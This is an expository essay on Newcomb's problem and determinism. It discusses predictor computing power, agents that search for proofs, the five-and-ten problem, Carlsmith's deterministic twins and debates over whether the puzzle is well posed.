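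Scriven discusses Herbert Simon's result that pollsters can sometimes publish a correct election forecast by allowing for its effect on voters. This works if the vote changes smoothly as the forecast changes, but may fail if the vote changes suddenly. Suppose that 60% of voters support a candidate, but a quarter of these supporters desert if the forecast shows the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% produces a vote of 45%, and any other forecast produces a vote of 60%, so no forecast is correct. If only a twelfth of the supporters deserted, the vote would be 55%, and a forecast of 55% would be correct.

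Similarly, an agent who chooses at random may be unable to falsify some forecasts. Scriven suggests that someone can falsify a forecast of their odds by choosing with the opposite odds, for example 70% instead of 30%. But this fails if the forecast is 50%. An agent can falsify every forecast only if its odds change suddenly at some point as the forecast varies. A deterministic agent's choice can only change suddenly, since there is nothing between taking one box and taking two.

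### The hidden premise in Scriven's proof

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that the proof needs both sides to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that this predictor wasn't powerful enough. If the agent runs out of time, they never learn which prediction to defy. But the amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does. They saw no reason to accept the assumption that both sides could have enough time in the same case, which they called the Compatibility Premise.

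Suppose, for example, that each side needs at least 1,000 more steps than the other to predict it. A predictor with 10,000 steps can predict an agent with 8,000 but not one with 12,000. If both have 10,000, neither can finish its prediction, so both have to guess. Giving one side more steps can change which side can predict the other, but it can't let both do so.

Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any predictor there could be an agent it can't predict, but denied that there could be an agent no predictor could predict. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. They also rejected a common reply to Scriven, that the predictor could simply reverse its first forecast, because an agent with enough computing power will duplicate and defy the final forecast however often the predictor revises it.

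The agent might instead have unlimited time to calculate and postpone choosing until they had worked out the prediction. But if an agent could have unlimited time, so could a predictor. Each would calculate until it finished, and if one finished, the other eventually could too. Both would then have had enough time, so the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson denied is possible even in principle.

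Their reply shows that Scriven's proof is incomplete, but it doesn't refute the Compatibility Premise in every case. One of their reasons for rejecting the premise was that it led to Scriven's conclusion, and that reason wouldn't persuade Scriven. The step counts above show that the premise is false if each side must run the other in full. If the predictor uses a shortcut that the agent can duplicate, both may finish, but the shortcut then mispredicts a contrary agent. Schlesinger (1977) continued the debate in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, denying that any evidence could establish the skill of the so-called predictor.

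### When greater computing power seems to hurt

A contrary agent uses the prediction to make the predictor wrong. An agent who wants only money can instead end up poorer by working out the prediction, with the predictor still right. People usually credit Gary Drescher with this problem, known as "agent simulates predictor".

In Drescher's problem, the predictor can't run the agent in detail, but it knows how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, and chooses by considering what would follow if its own program gave each possible answer.

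The agent runs its simulation and learns what the predictor has done. It now regards the contents of the opaque box as known and independent of its answer, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can't reproduce the simulation, but it can follow this reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have treated the prediction as depending on its answer, taken only the opaque box and received $1,000,000.

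In a formal model of the problem, the agent and the predictor search for proofs instead of using simulation. The model uses two standard sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) for whole numbers and ZFC for set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that PA never proves anything false about whole numbers. The agent looks for a proof that one of its choices leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and makes the first choice for which it finds a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do.

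| | Arrangement that succeeds | Arrangement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Weaker axioms (PA), long search | Stronger axioms (ZFC), short search |
| Agent | Stronger axioms (ZFC), short search | Weaker axioms (PA), long search |
| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that the predictor's axioms are reliable and that the predictor, given enough time, can trace the agent's whole calculation. It follows that the box is full if and only if the agent takes one box, so the agent can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. It can't find a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If it did, it would take both boxes, the predictor would foresee this and the payoff would be only $1,000, so the agent would have proved something false in ZFC.

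When the agent uses PA and has the longer search, it can trace the predictor's calculation instead. If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both boxes. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the most the agent can prove it will get is $1,000, again by taking both. The predictor can give a short proof of all this in ZFC, without tracing the agent's long search, so it leaves the box empty.

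This doesn't show that computing power alone causes the loss, because the agent in the second arrangement also has weaker axioms. It can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no guarantee that the prediction will be right. Perhaps such an agent should take both boxes. It is still troubling that the agent can prove that one-boxing would leave it with nothing, when an agent whose simpler reasoning reliably led to one-boxing would have received $1,000,000.

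One proposed solution has the agent decide how much to calculate before it starts. The agent can work out from a short argument that agents who simulate the predictor get $1,000, while agents who one-box after a short argument get $1,000,000. It therefore takes one box without running the simulation. The predictor can follow reasoning this short, so it fills the box. An agent that learned from experience might discover this if the game were repeated, because it would find the million more often when it left its extra computing power unused.

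The solution is somewhat at odds with the black-box assumption. An agent that ran the whole simulation and then took one box anyway would make the same choice, but the predictor might be unable to prove that it would. The agent could then find the box empty because its reasoning was too hard to follow. Defenders of CDT would also deny that the agent loses anything by running the simulation. By the time the agent finishes it, the box is already empty, and taking both boxes is the only way to get any money.

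An agent with so much computing power could also contradict the prediction by taking both boxes whenever its simulation showed a full box and only one whenever it showed an empty box. Any prediction would then be wrong. Drescher's problem avoids this by assuming that the agent prefers $1,000 to proving the predictor wrong.

### What a predictor needs besides a copy

A copy can give a reliable prediction only if an information barrier stops the agent's choice from depending on the forecast. A closed box is enough for most people, since they have no other way to find out what is inside. But if the predictor sorts people into groups, an agent could get past the barrier without exotic equipment because, as Neal notes, the agent could carry out the same survey of how each group tends to choose. Scriven argues that even God can know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us or by taking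 away our capacity to be contrary.

A flaw in the barrier isn't always worth exploiting. A commenter on cousin_it's post imagined a predictor that tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and shows the copy the opposite result. Suppose the agent's policy is to take one box on heads and both on tails. On tails, the copy sees heads and takes one box, so the agent collects $1,001,000. On heads, the copy sees tails and takes both, so the agent's one box is empty. With a fair coin, the average is $500,500, less than the $1,000,000 from always taking one box. The policy would be better only if the coin landed tails more than 99.9% of the time.

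If the agent would use the forecast to defy it, the predictor also needs enough of an advantage in resources to finish a calculation that the agent can't duplicate in time. cousin_it complained that forbidding the agent to use a scanner limits how rational the agent can be. But if Lewis and Richardson are right, a contrary agent and a predictor can't both have all the computing power they need, so the agent must be limited for the predictor to be reliable. Agents who don't try to defy the forecast need no such limit. In Drescher's problem, for example, the predictor is right about an agent far more powerful than itself.

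Finally, the agent has to halt, because a predictor that runs a copy gets no answer from an agent who deliberates forever. One commenter suggested giving the agent an hour and treating anyone who took longer as a two-boxer. The predictor could then run the copy for a simulated hour and always have a forecast. An agent who spent the hour trying to simulate the predictor would run out of time, because the predictor's calculation includes that whole hour. The agent would then count as a two-boxer, so they would do better to take one box before the hour was up.

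## Whether a deterministic agent has two options

A deterministic agent's program, starting state and input determine whether it will take one box or both, so the predictor has only one answer to copy, and the agent will never perform the other act from that state. Yet under EDT, CDT and FDT, the agent chooses by comparing the two acts. If the agent is going to take one box, the meaning of "if I took both" is unclear, because no possible world with exactly the same past and laws of nature contains that choice.

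A less accurate predictor would not give a deterministic agent a second option, because determinism makes one of the choices impossible whoever does the predicting. An infallible predictor also makes it impossible for choice and forecast to differ, so nobody can leave with $0 or $1,001,000. A deterministic two-boxer who faces Neal's predictor, which only sorts people into groups, may get $1,001,000 through a wrong forecast, but still couldn't have chosen differently from the same state.

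### Deliberating when the outcome is settled

Some people conclude that there is nothing to decide. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, quotes several of them. Don Locke thought an infallible predictor's record gives agents every reason to believe they have no choice. Bar-Hillel and Margalit held that the illusion of free choice would remain, and that people would have to behave as if it were real. Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes and probably lose the million, as a futile vote for free will. One online critic compares asking what to choose to asking what an already wired circuit should output.

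Mackie's complaint was narrower. It concerned only a player whose earlier character already settles the choice, so that no advice could change it.

Compatibilists, who believe that determinism leaves room for genuine choice, reply that deliberation helps determine the outcome. A calculator will certainly show 56 for seven times eight, but only because it does the multiplication. Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, illustrates the point with a virtual world that contains somewhat intelligent agents and runs on a program that fixes its starting conditions and everything that follows. Drescher argues that these agents still make choices in a reasonable sense of the word.

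In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) also considers a pedestrian in a deterministic universe who is deciding whether to cross a road. The traffic and the pedestrian's decision are both already settled. The pedestrian would still be foolish to step out without looking, because people who cross only when their reasoning tells them it is safe tend to cross when it is safe. Drescher thinks one-boxing is sensible for a similar reason. A defender of CDT can agree about the pedestrian without endorsing one-boxing, because the pedestrian looks at the traffic before deciding, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem can't see into the opaque box.

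Mackie's complaint therefore applies to a player that no argument could persuade, such as a one-line program that always returns "one box". It is less convincing for a player disposed to follow good arguments. An argument might persuade that player to take one box, and the predictor might have foreseen that it would.

Even if the agent does make a choice, people disagree about what it has the power to do. thiagovscoelho quotes two arguments by Terence Horgan about an infallible predictor. In the first, if the box is full, the agent has the power to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. If the box is empty, it has the power to get $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking one. Taking both is better in each case. In the second, the agent has no power to falsify the forecast, so it can only take both boxes and get $1,000, or take one and get $1,000,000. Horgan wanted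 to defend one-boxing but couldn't show that it was the only rational choice.

The argument for taking both boxes holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, while the argument for taking one box holds the predictor's accuracy fixed. Neither argument follows from determinism alone, which implies only that the agent will do one particular thing.

### Changing the past late or early

Toby Ord, commenting on cousin_it's 2009 post, suggested a standard way to understand "could" in a deterministic universe. "You could choose both boxes" means you would have chosen both if you had wanted to. The answer to Newcomb's problem then depends on how your wants came to be different.

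Suppose an agent is about to take one box, but a second before it does, a tiny violation of the laws of nature makes it want both. The predictor filled the box yesterday and couldn't have foreseen this, so the agent gets $1,001,000. If we evaluate the options this way, the agent should take both boxes.

If the change had come before the predictor measured the agent, or the universe had begun in a slightly different state, the predictor would have measured an agent who was going to take both boxes and would have left the opaque box empty. The agent would have received $1,000, so one-boxing is better. Ord concluded that one-boxers and two-boxers interpret the same hypothetical in different but equally valid ways.

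Philosophers had already disagreed about this. Lewis thought that we normally work out what would have happened by keeping the past as it was for as long as possible. thiagovscoelho gives the example that a match wouldn't have lit if nobody had struck it. In special contexts we reason backwards instead, and say that if the match hadn't lit, nobody would have struck it. Lewis denied that Newcomb's problem is one of those contexts.

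According to Craig, Horgan argued that the agent should ignore possible worlds in which the predictor is wrong, because the agent is almost certain that the predictor has forecast the actual choice correctly. Craig agrees, and says that supporters of Lewis can only repeat their original intuition. But Horgan's argument relies on a disputed step. Even if the agent is certain that the forecast matches the choice they will actually make, it doesn't follow that the forecast would still have matched if they had chosen differently.

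The late change also has a drawback, because it requires the laws of nature to fail. Adam Elga used a bet on those laws to challenge CDT. As Fusco describes it, an agent is confident that a certain set of deterministic laws is true. Raising a hand is a bet that they are true, and keeping it down is a bet that they are false. The agent should clearly raise the hand.

Suppose that the winning bet pays $100, the agent is certain of the laws, and the past is equally likely to lead to either act. If the agent keeps the past fixed and imagines an act that the past doesn't lead to, the laws must have failed in the imagined case, so a bet on them loses and a bet against them wins.

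Value of raising the hand = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = $50

Value of keeping it down = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = $50

The two bets look equally good, even though the agent is certain the laws are true. If we keep the laws fixed and imagine a different past, the bets get the right values, $100 and $0. But in Newcomb's problem, a different past can include a different forecast, and letting the forecast vary favours one-boxing.

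A defender of CDT might want to keep both the laws and the forecast fixed, since raising a hand or choosing a box affects neither. In Fusco's version of this rule, supposing an act shouldn't change the probability of anything the agent is certain is causally independent of that act. Elga's challenge therefore includes a second bet, a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. If the predictor has applied those laws to a complete description of the past, the laws and the forecast together settle what the agent will do, so nobody can consistently keep both fixed while supposing that the agent does something else. Elga argues that no method of supposing an act can recommend both the right bet on the laws and two-boxing in this second problem.

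### Changing the starting state or the function's output

The machine made of cogs and punched tape doesn't know its own starting state, so it instead compares the states that lead to one-boxing with those that lead to two-boxing. Each hypothetical describes a way the machine might really have started, so it doesn't have to imagine that any physical law is broken or that its mechanism works differently.

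Since the state settles the choice, "I began in a one-boxing state" and "I take one box" are true in exactly the same cases. Averaging the payoff over the one-boxing states, weighted by their probabilities, is therefore the EDT calculation, and it has the same problem with lesions. If a lesion is more common among the states that lead to smoking, the machine will count this against smoking. The method also requires that the machine be unable to read its starting state and work out where it leads, since doing so would rule out one of the two sets of states.

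FDT changes something else, which Soares and Fallenstein explain by comparing FDT with CDT. In one standard version of CDT, the agent draws a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate an option, the agent cuts the arrows that lead into the act, sets the act to that option, and follows the arrows that lead out. The prediction isn't an effect of the act, so it stays the same.

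The other method adds the output of the agent's decision function to the diagram, with arrows from it to both the prediction and the act. The agent sets that output to "one box" or "both" and follows the arrows, so the prediction and the act change together.

The table compares the four methods using an agent who in fact takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The predictor never makes mistakes under the normal laws.

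| What changes | What stays the same | What taking both would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's desires, just before the choice | The forecast and the money | $1,001,000 |
| The agent's desires, before the predictor's measurement | The predictor's accuracy | $1,000 |
| The agent's starting state | The agent's design and the laws of nature | $1,000 |
| The output of the agent's function, wherever something computes it | The rest of the world, apart from the effects of that output | $1,000 |

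Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT relies on "impossible interventions". For example, an agent using CDT may suppose that it defects while its exact deterministic copy cooperates. But FDT also requires the agent to suppose something impossible. A different output would change a fact of mathematics, whereas Ord's late change breaks only a law of nature.

### When a false supposition implies anything

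The trouble is clearest when an agent, or someone evaluating it, knows exactly what the program will do. EDT needs the expected payoff given each act. If the agent is certain that it won't perform an act, that act has probability zero, and the usual conditional probabilities given that act are undefined.

CDT can run into the same problem. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, considers a version that calculates the value of each act given a full account of how outcomes depend on what the agent does. If determinism is true and this account includes everything that leads up to the choice, it is compatible with only one of the acts, so the value of the other is undefined. A less detailed account, such as "the opaque box is full", avoids this because it is compatible with both acts. The standard CDT calculation takes this approach, using only the probability that the predictor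 forecast one-boxing.

Adding a little uncertainty doesn't always help EDT. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always takes the worse of two options and takes the better one only if cosmic rays have disrupted it. Suppose the options are a $5 note and a $10 note, and an agent hit by cosmic rays needs an $8 repair. An agent that takes the $10 has almost certainly been hit, so EDT values that option at about $2. EDT values the $5 note at about $5 and recommends taking it. But taking the $10 doesn't cause the damage, so an undamaged agent could have taken it and kept all $10.

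An agent could avoid probabilities and try to prove what would follow from each act. In ordinary logic, however, a false statement implies every other statement, a rule known as the principle of explosion. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "low" in an environment that pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". Anyone who can read the program can prove that it doesn't return "medium", and therefore that if it returned "medium", the payoff would be 3. They can also prove that the payoff would be 1, or that anything else would follow.

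A procedure that searches for the best provable outcome might therefore pick "medium" as the program's best option, although "high" has a higher payoff. The example also raises the question of which systems have options at all. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "low" written on it is an agent, and if not, how complex a decision procedure must be for the system using it to count as an agent.

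### The five-and-ten problem

The same logical fact can lead an agent to harm itself. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note and receives whichever it takes. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs of statements like this one:

"If I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars."

The agent looks for a proof that it gets x if it takes the $5 and y if it takes the $10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The agent would therefore take the $5 if it proved the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." This flaw is easy to miss because the $10 note is obviously worth more.

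1. Suppose the agent's search would find a proof of this statement.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent would take the $5.
3. It would receive $5, so the first half of the statement would be true.
4. It would not take the $10, so the second half would also be true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.
5. So if the agent's search would find a proof of the statement, the statement is true.

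By Löb's theorem, if a standard system of axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5 if it searches long enough.

Nothing in the proof is false. "If I take the $10, I get $0" is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent might prove that one-boxing would leave it with nothing, and take both boxes because of the proof. The statement it proved would then be true only because the agent didn't one-box.

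Changing the order of the search avoids the problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that works down from the best possible outcome, like the proof-searching agent in the model of Drescher's problem. For each outcome, it searches for a proof that some act leads to it, and it performs the first act for which it finds one. Here it looks for an act that yields $10, proves that taking the $10 does so, and takes the $10.

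The procedure works because the agent would immediately contradict any proof that it won't perform a given act. Suppose the agent could prove that it won't take the $5. By explosion, it could then prove that taking the $5 leads to $10. If it checked that act first, it would take the $5, and its axioms would have proved something false. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general result that, as long as its axioms are consistent, this procedure reliably finds the best option among those whose outcomes it can prove.

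The agent is still deterministic and has only one possible output, but it can't prove in advance which act it will reject. This gives the compatibilist's idea of an open option a precise meaning, though only for an ideal agent, because the procedure has to determine whether a proof of any length exists, and no ordinary computer can always do that. The procedure also doesn't help an outsider evaluate the program that always returns "low", because that program won't do anything to contradict the outsider's proof.

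### Two deterministic twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a simpler case to argue that CDT considers the wrong possibilities. Someone makes a perfect copy of a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The two systems run in separate simulations, light years apart, with identical inputs. Each is in a room with a whiteboard and some markers, and can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

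The payoffs are the same as in Lewis's dilemma between replicas, and CDT recommends taking the $1,000. Suppose one twin thinks there is a 99% chance that the other will take the $1,000. Under CDT, the expected value is $10,000 for sending the money and $11,000 for taking the $1,000. Carlsmith objects that a twin who sends the money should expect $1,000,000 instead, because the other twin will certainly send the money too.

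Whatever one twin writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's, at the same point in the simulation. If someone offered them $10 million to make the boards differ, they would fail however hard they tried. Carlsmith concludes that each twin effectively controls what the other does, although no signal could pass between them in time.

Carlsmith extends this to the past. Suppose someone copies an agent on Monday and locks the copy away, and the agent makes a choice on Friday. If someone later runs the copy with Friday's inputs, it will make the same choice. The agent's choice doesn't change anything about Monday, but according to Carlsmith it settles what the agent's Monday state was always going to lead to. In a deterministic world, the future is as fixed as the past, so people who think we can still control the future shouldn't reject control over the past just because the past is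 fixed.

Nate Soares, one of FDT's developers, replied that the case seems strange because people assume that "you" refers to a single body. If the same mind is running in two places, Soares thinks there is no further fact about which one is you, and both bodies move when you act. But most predictors don't reproduce the whole mind. Soares imagines Omega's little sister, Omicron, who can tell how many boxes you will take but not what you would draw on a whiteboard. She has worked out only the part of your thinking that determines how many boxes you take. Soares would say that this shared reasoning controls both the forecast and your choice, but that you as a whole person don't control the past.

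Carlsmith expected the case to keep feeling somewhat magical, and suspected that the disagreement was partly about the best way to talk. Either way of talking leads to the same advice, that the twins should send the money and an agent facing Omicron should take one box.

Soares also argued that the dispute doesn't depend on fallible predictors. Suppose a predictor has a 95% chance of reasoning correctly about the agent and otherwise tosses a coin, so it is right 97.5% of the time. Everyone agrees that two-boxing is better by $1,000 if the predictor tosses a coin. Soares thinks one-boxing is better by $999,000 if it reasons correctly.

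Overall gain from one-boxing = 0.95 × 999,000 − 0.05 × 1,000 = $949,000

This is the same as the EDT gain for a predictor that is 97.5% accurate. A defender of CDT must therefore reject the $999,000 and say that two-boxing is better by $1,000 even when the predictor is certain to be right.

### Fourny's weaker definition of free choice

*Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) traces the disagreement to two definitions of freedom. "Independent" free choice means that if the agent had chosen differently, everything the choice can't causally affect would have been the same. "Contingent" free choice requires only that the agent could have chosen differently, meaning that they do so in some possible world, where the past may also be different.

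Under independent free choice, a one-boxer who finds $1,000,000 would have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Contingent free choice allows the further assumption that the prediction would have been right whatever the agent had chosen, in which case they would have got $1,000 by taking both. Fourny thinks both lines of reasoning are equally rational, and so doesn't regard the problem as a paradox.

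Fourny applies the second approach to a game between Peter, a baker, and Mary, a customer. Peter can keep a loaf or hand it over, and Mary can then pay or not.

| Outcome | Peter | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Peter keeps the loaf | 0 | 0 |
| Peter hands it over and Mary pays | 1 | 1 |
| Peter hands it over and Mary doesn't pay | −1 | 2 |

Under the usual assumptions, Mary would rather not pay once she has the loaf. Peter foresees this and keeps the loaf, so both get 0. Fourny instead assumes that the players would predict each other correctly whatever they did. If Mary were going to leave without paying, Peter would have known and kept the loaf, so she can't take it without paying. If Peter hands over the loaf, Mary must therefore pay, and both get 1.

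This resembles the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Mary already has the loaf in her hands when she reasons that, if she didn't pay, she would never have received it. A defender of CDT would say that she can see this isn't true. Fourny replies that Mary only needs to believe the hypothetical to act on it, but that doesn't show that she should believe it.

Fourny also appeals to quantum physics, the paper's main subject. If two physicists far apart each measure one of a pair of entangled particles along the same axis, they always get the same result. Fourny says that if one had found "down" instead of "up", the other would have too. This may be dependence without causation, but it gives neither physicist control over what the other finds, because each can choose which axis to measure but not which result to get.

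### Whether correlation amounts to control

Defenders of CDT say much the same about the twins. According to Craig, Lewis thought the essential point in Newcomb's problem was that getting the million is causally independent of what the agent does now. An agent can be certain that two things will match without being able to use one to bring about the other.

One reason to doubt that the twins control each other is that the relationship runs equally in both directions. A driver controls a car and the car doesn't control the driver, but if the first twin controls the second, the second also controls the first. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, accepts that "quasi-causing" is reciprocal. Leslie also admits that each person in a perfectly symmetrical universe acts for their own reasons. If you saw a snake creeping up on your double, you would run from the matching snake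 behind you, and your double would run out of its own fear.

Leslie still thinks the correlation is enough to guide a choice. In one example, a computer replica of Leslie appears on a screen. Whenever Leslie bites their tongue, waves their arms or suddenly reaches for a button, the replica does the same, like a reflection in a mirror. Leslie gets a million minutes out of prison if both press the first button, but only a thousand if both press the second. The second button gives Leslie a thousand more minutes whatever the replica does, but Leslie thinks nobody who had watched the replica would press it for that reason.

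Leslie then replaces the replica with an actor who watches and tries to imitate each movement. The payoff table is the same, and the second button still has the higher payoff in each column. But here everyone should press the first, because doing so will probably cause the actor to press it too. Leslie concludes that we can't rely on the table without asking how the two choices are connected. CDT's defenders agree, and say this is why it matters to them that the agent can influence the actor but not the replica.

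They can also answer Carlsmith's complaint about the $10,000. CDT uses the two values to measure how much difference the act makes, so the $10,000 isn't a forecast of what a twin will have after sending the money. The difference is $1,000 whatever probability the twin starts with. A twin who takes the $1,000 can say that it has $1,000 more than it would have had if it had sent the money. *Two-boxing is irrational* objects to aims that agents can describe only with this kind of "would", and the objection is stronger for the twins because neither could ever have sent the money alone.

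People often rely on hypotheticals about choices that were never going to happen. After a crash, a careful driver can truly say that she would have been hurt without her seat belt, even if her character and upbringing made it certain that she would wear it. We understand her by imagining that the belt was unfastened and the crash happened anyway. CDT's defenders ask us to imagine one twin choosing differently in the same way, with everything that the choice can't causally affect left as it was. Carlsmith replies that the driver's habits settled whether she wore the belt but not whether the other car hit her, whereas the same program settles both twins' choices.

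## Whether the puzzle is well posed once the assumptions are stated

Critics of Newcomb's problem make three complaints. Some think the story contradicts itself, some think it leaves out information the agent needs, and some think it is coherent and complete but that no rational agent could ever face it.

### What "reliable" means

Isaac Levi, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975), thought that the usual story is incomplete. As Neal reports the argument, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that the overall probability of a correct prediction is close to 1, and held that this does not determine the answer. EDT needs the probability of a correct prediction given that the agent takes one box (r₁) and the probability given that the agent takes both (r₂).

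EDT value of one-boxing = r₁ × 1,000,000

EDT value of two-boxing = 1,000 + (1 − r₂) × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher value if r₁ + r₂ is more than 1.001, where r₁ is the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and r₂ is its accuracy for two-boxers. Overall accuracy is the average of r₁ and r₂, weighted by how many people make each choice, so it can be high even when r₁ is tiny if hardly anyone one-boxes.

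Suppose 990 of every 1,000 people take both boxes. One predictor fills the opaque box for ten of every 1,000, picked at random. Another correctly predicts the choices of 98% of one-boxers and 98% of two-boxers.

| | Fills ten boxes at random | Right about 98% of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for one-boxers | 1% | 98% |
| Accuracy for two-boxers | 99% | 98% |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 98% |
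| EDT value of one-boxing | $10,000 | $980,000 |
| EDT value of two-boxing | $11,000 | $21,000 |

The first predictor has no skill, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. But anyone who heard only the overall figure would think the two predictors were equally good.

The proportion of forecasts that come true can mislead in the same way. Suppose 90% of forecasts of each kind come true, but the predictor forecasts one-boxing for only one person in 10,000. Nearly all the one-boxers are people who were forecast to take both boxes, and fewer than one in 1,000 of them find the million. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth about $899 and two-boxing about $1,011.

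Neal's stipulation that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers answers Levi's complaint, but many versions of the problem don't include it. Yudkowsky's Omega, for example, has been right about 100 people. If 99 of them took both boxes, its record includes only a single one-boxer.

### Whether the two sides assume different probabilities

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) also consider the story incomplete, but for a different reason. Benford had worked with William Newcomb, who told him he would take only the opaque box because there was no point in fighting a God-like being.

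Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer "Fearful" and the two-boxer "Realist". They argue that the two players make different assumptions about who controls which probabilities. The probability of any combination of choice and forecast can be broken down in two ways.

Fearful: P(choice and forecast) = P(forecast given choice) × P(choice)

Realist: P(choice and forecast) = P(choice given forecast) × P(forecast)

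Fearful assumes that the predictor controls how well the forecast matches the choice, while the agent controls only the probability of each choice. Realist assumes that the predictor controls only the probability of each forecast, and that the agent can set the probability of each choice freely, regardless of the forecast. A longer version of the paper gives the expected payoff in each case. With p as the probability that the agent one-boxes, R as the predictor's accuracy and q as the probability of a one-boxing forecast, the payoffs simplify as follows.

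Fearful's payoff = p × R × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × [1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000]

Realist's payoff = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

Fearful does best with p = 1 if the predictor is accurate enough, and Realist does best with p = 0 whatever q is.

Wolpert and Benford prove that both sets of assumptions can't hold at once. Suppose the predictor is right for 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and an agent chooses by tossing a coin that is independent of the forecast. At that accuracy, the opaque box is full 90% of the time when the agent takes one box and 10% of the time when they take both. But because the coin is independent of the forecast, the box must be full equally often in both cases. Only agents certain to take one box or certain to take both avoid this contradiction. Even then, their choice determines how likely each forecast is, which Realist assumed was up to the predictor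 alone.

The same conflict arises at any accuracy above 50%, so Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a "red herring". They conclude that the paradox disappears once we specify which of the two games the agent is playing.

They are right that no story can guarantee both a 90% accurate predictor and a choice statistically independent of the forecast. But Neal objects that the second reading discards the problem's defining feature, the predictor's skill, and that two-boxers don't need that reading. A choice and a forecast can be correlated even if neither causes the other. For example, if half of 1,000 agents one-box and the predictor is 90% accurate, its forecasts are correlated with their choices, whatever the causal relation between them.

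| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who take one box | 450 | 50 |
| Agents who take both boxes | 50 | 450 |

Both sides can accept these numbers. EDT calculates each act's value from its own row, giving $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. CDT uses the overall proportion of full boxes, 50%, for both acts, giving $500,000 and $501,000, because taking the transparent box doesn't change what is in the opaque one. That lack of influence is compatible with a strong correlation between choice and forecast.

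Wolpert and Benford say that their solution requires only standard probability theory and the principle of maximising expected payoff, and avoids controversial ideas such as causation. But they calculate expected payoffs from the joint probabilities of choice and forecast, and EDT and CDT disagree about whether an agent should do that. They also say that nothing changes if the "prediction" comes after the choice. A defender of CDT would ask whether the choice influences this later prediction, because if it does, one-boxing helps to put the million in the box.

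### Whether perfect prediction rules out a later choice

Another argument, from an online discussion, is that the story contradicts itself. It describes a predictor that can't be wrong and an agent who chooses after the prediction is made. If the predictor has foreseen two-boxing, the agent can't one-box, and so has nothing left to choose. On this view, we have to give up either the infallible predictor or the agent's choice.

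If we keep the perfect predictor, it is like an engineer who reads and tests the agent's code before filling the boxes. The only real decision is then which program to submit, and everyone should submit one that takes one box. If we instead keep the agent's later choice, the engineer's forecast must have no connection with the agent, perhaps because a bug made the engineer test somebody else's code. Everyone should then take both boxes. On this view, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree only because they have different situations in mind.

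*Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* extends the argument. In one of its examples, a programmer writes a program to play many rounds, and a signal indicates whether the engineer filled the boxes after reading the program's code or at random. One-boxers and two-boxers would write the same program, which takes one box in the first case and both in the second. Then the computers break down, and the programmer has to sit at a keypad and press whichever button the program would have chosen. If any answer differs from the program's, the session starts again, so the programmer no longer chooses which button to press.

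The essay concludes that someone scanned by a perfect predictor is in a similar position, and that they made the real decision before the scan, when they last thought about a problem of this kind. It proposes a general rule that an agent makes no decisions once all their later actions are settled.

This rule excludes too much. In a deterministic universe, the initial conditions and the laws settle every action, so under the rule nobody would ever decide anything, including which program to submit. The rule also seems wrong about people who first hear of Newcomb's problem after the scan. The scan might reveal where their thinking will lead, but they haven't done that thinking yet. Spohn holds that later deliberation only reveals a view the agent already had. Neal makes a related objection to this, that people sometimes reconsider an opinion and reach a quite different one.

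A compatibilist can accept both that the act is predictable and that the agent freely chooses it, since the agent's later deliberation can still produce the act. Neal similarly requires only that agents be free to reconsider "in the ordinary sense", which need not mean that their choices are undetermined.

Newcomb's problem can be written as a program that calls the agent's function once to fill the box and again to choose. The first answer always matches the second, and the second call still makes the choice. These two claims are consistent because a working program satisfies both. It is hard to say what would have happened if the function had given a different answer, but the same is true of any deterministic choice.

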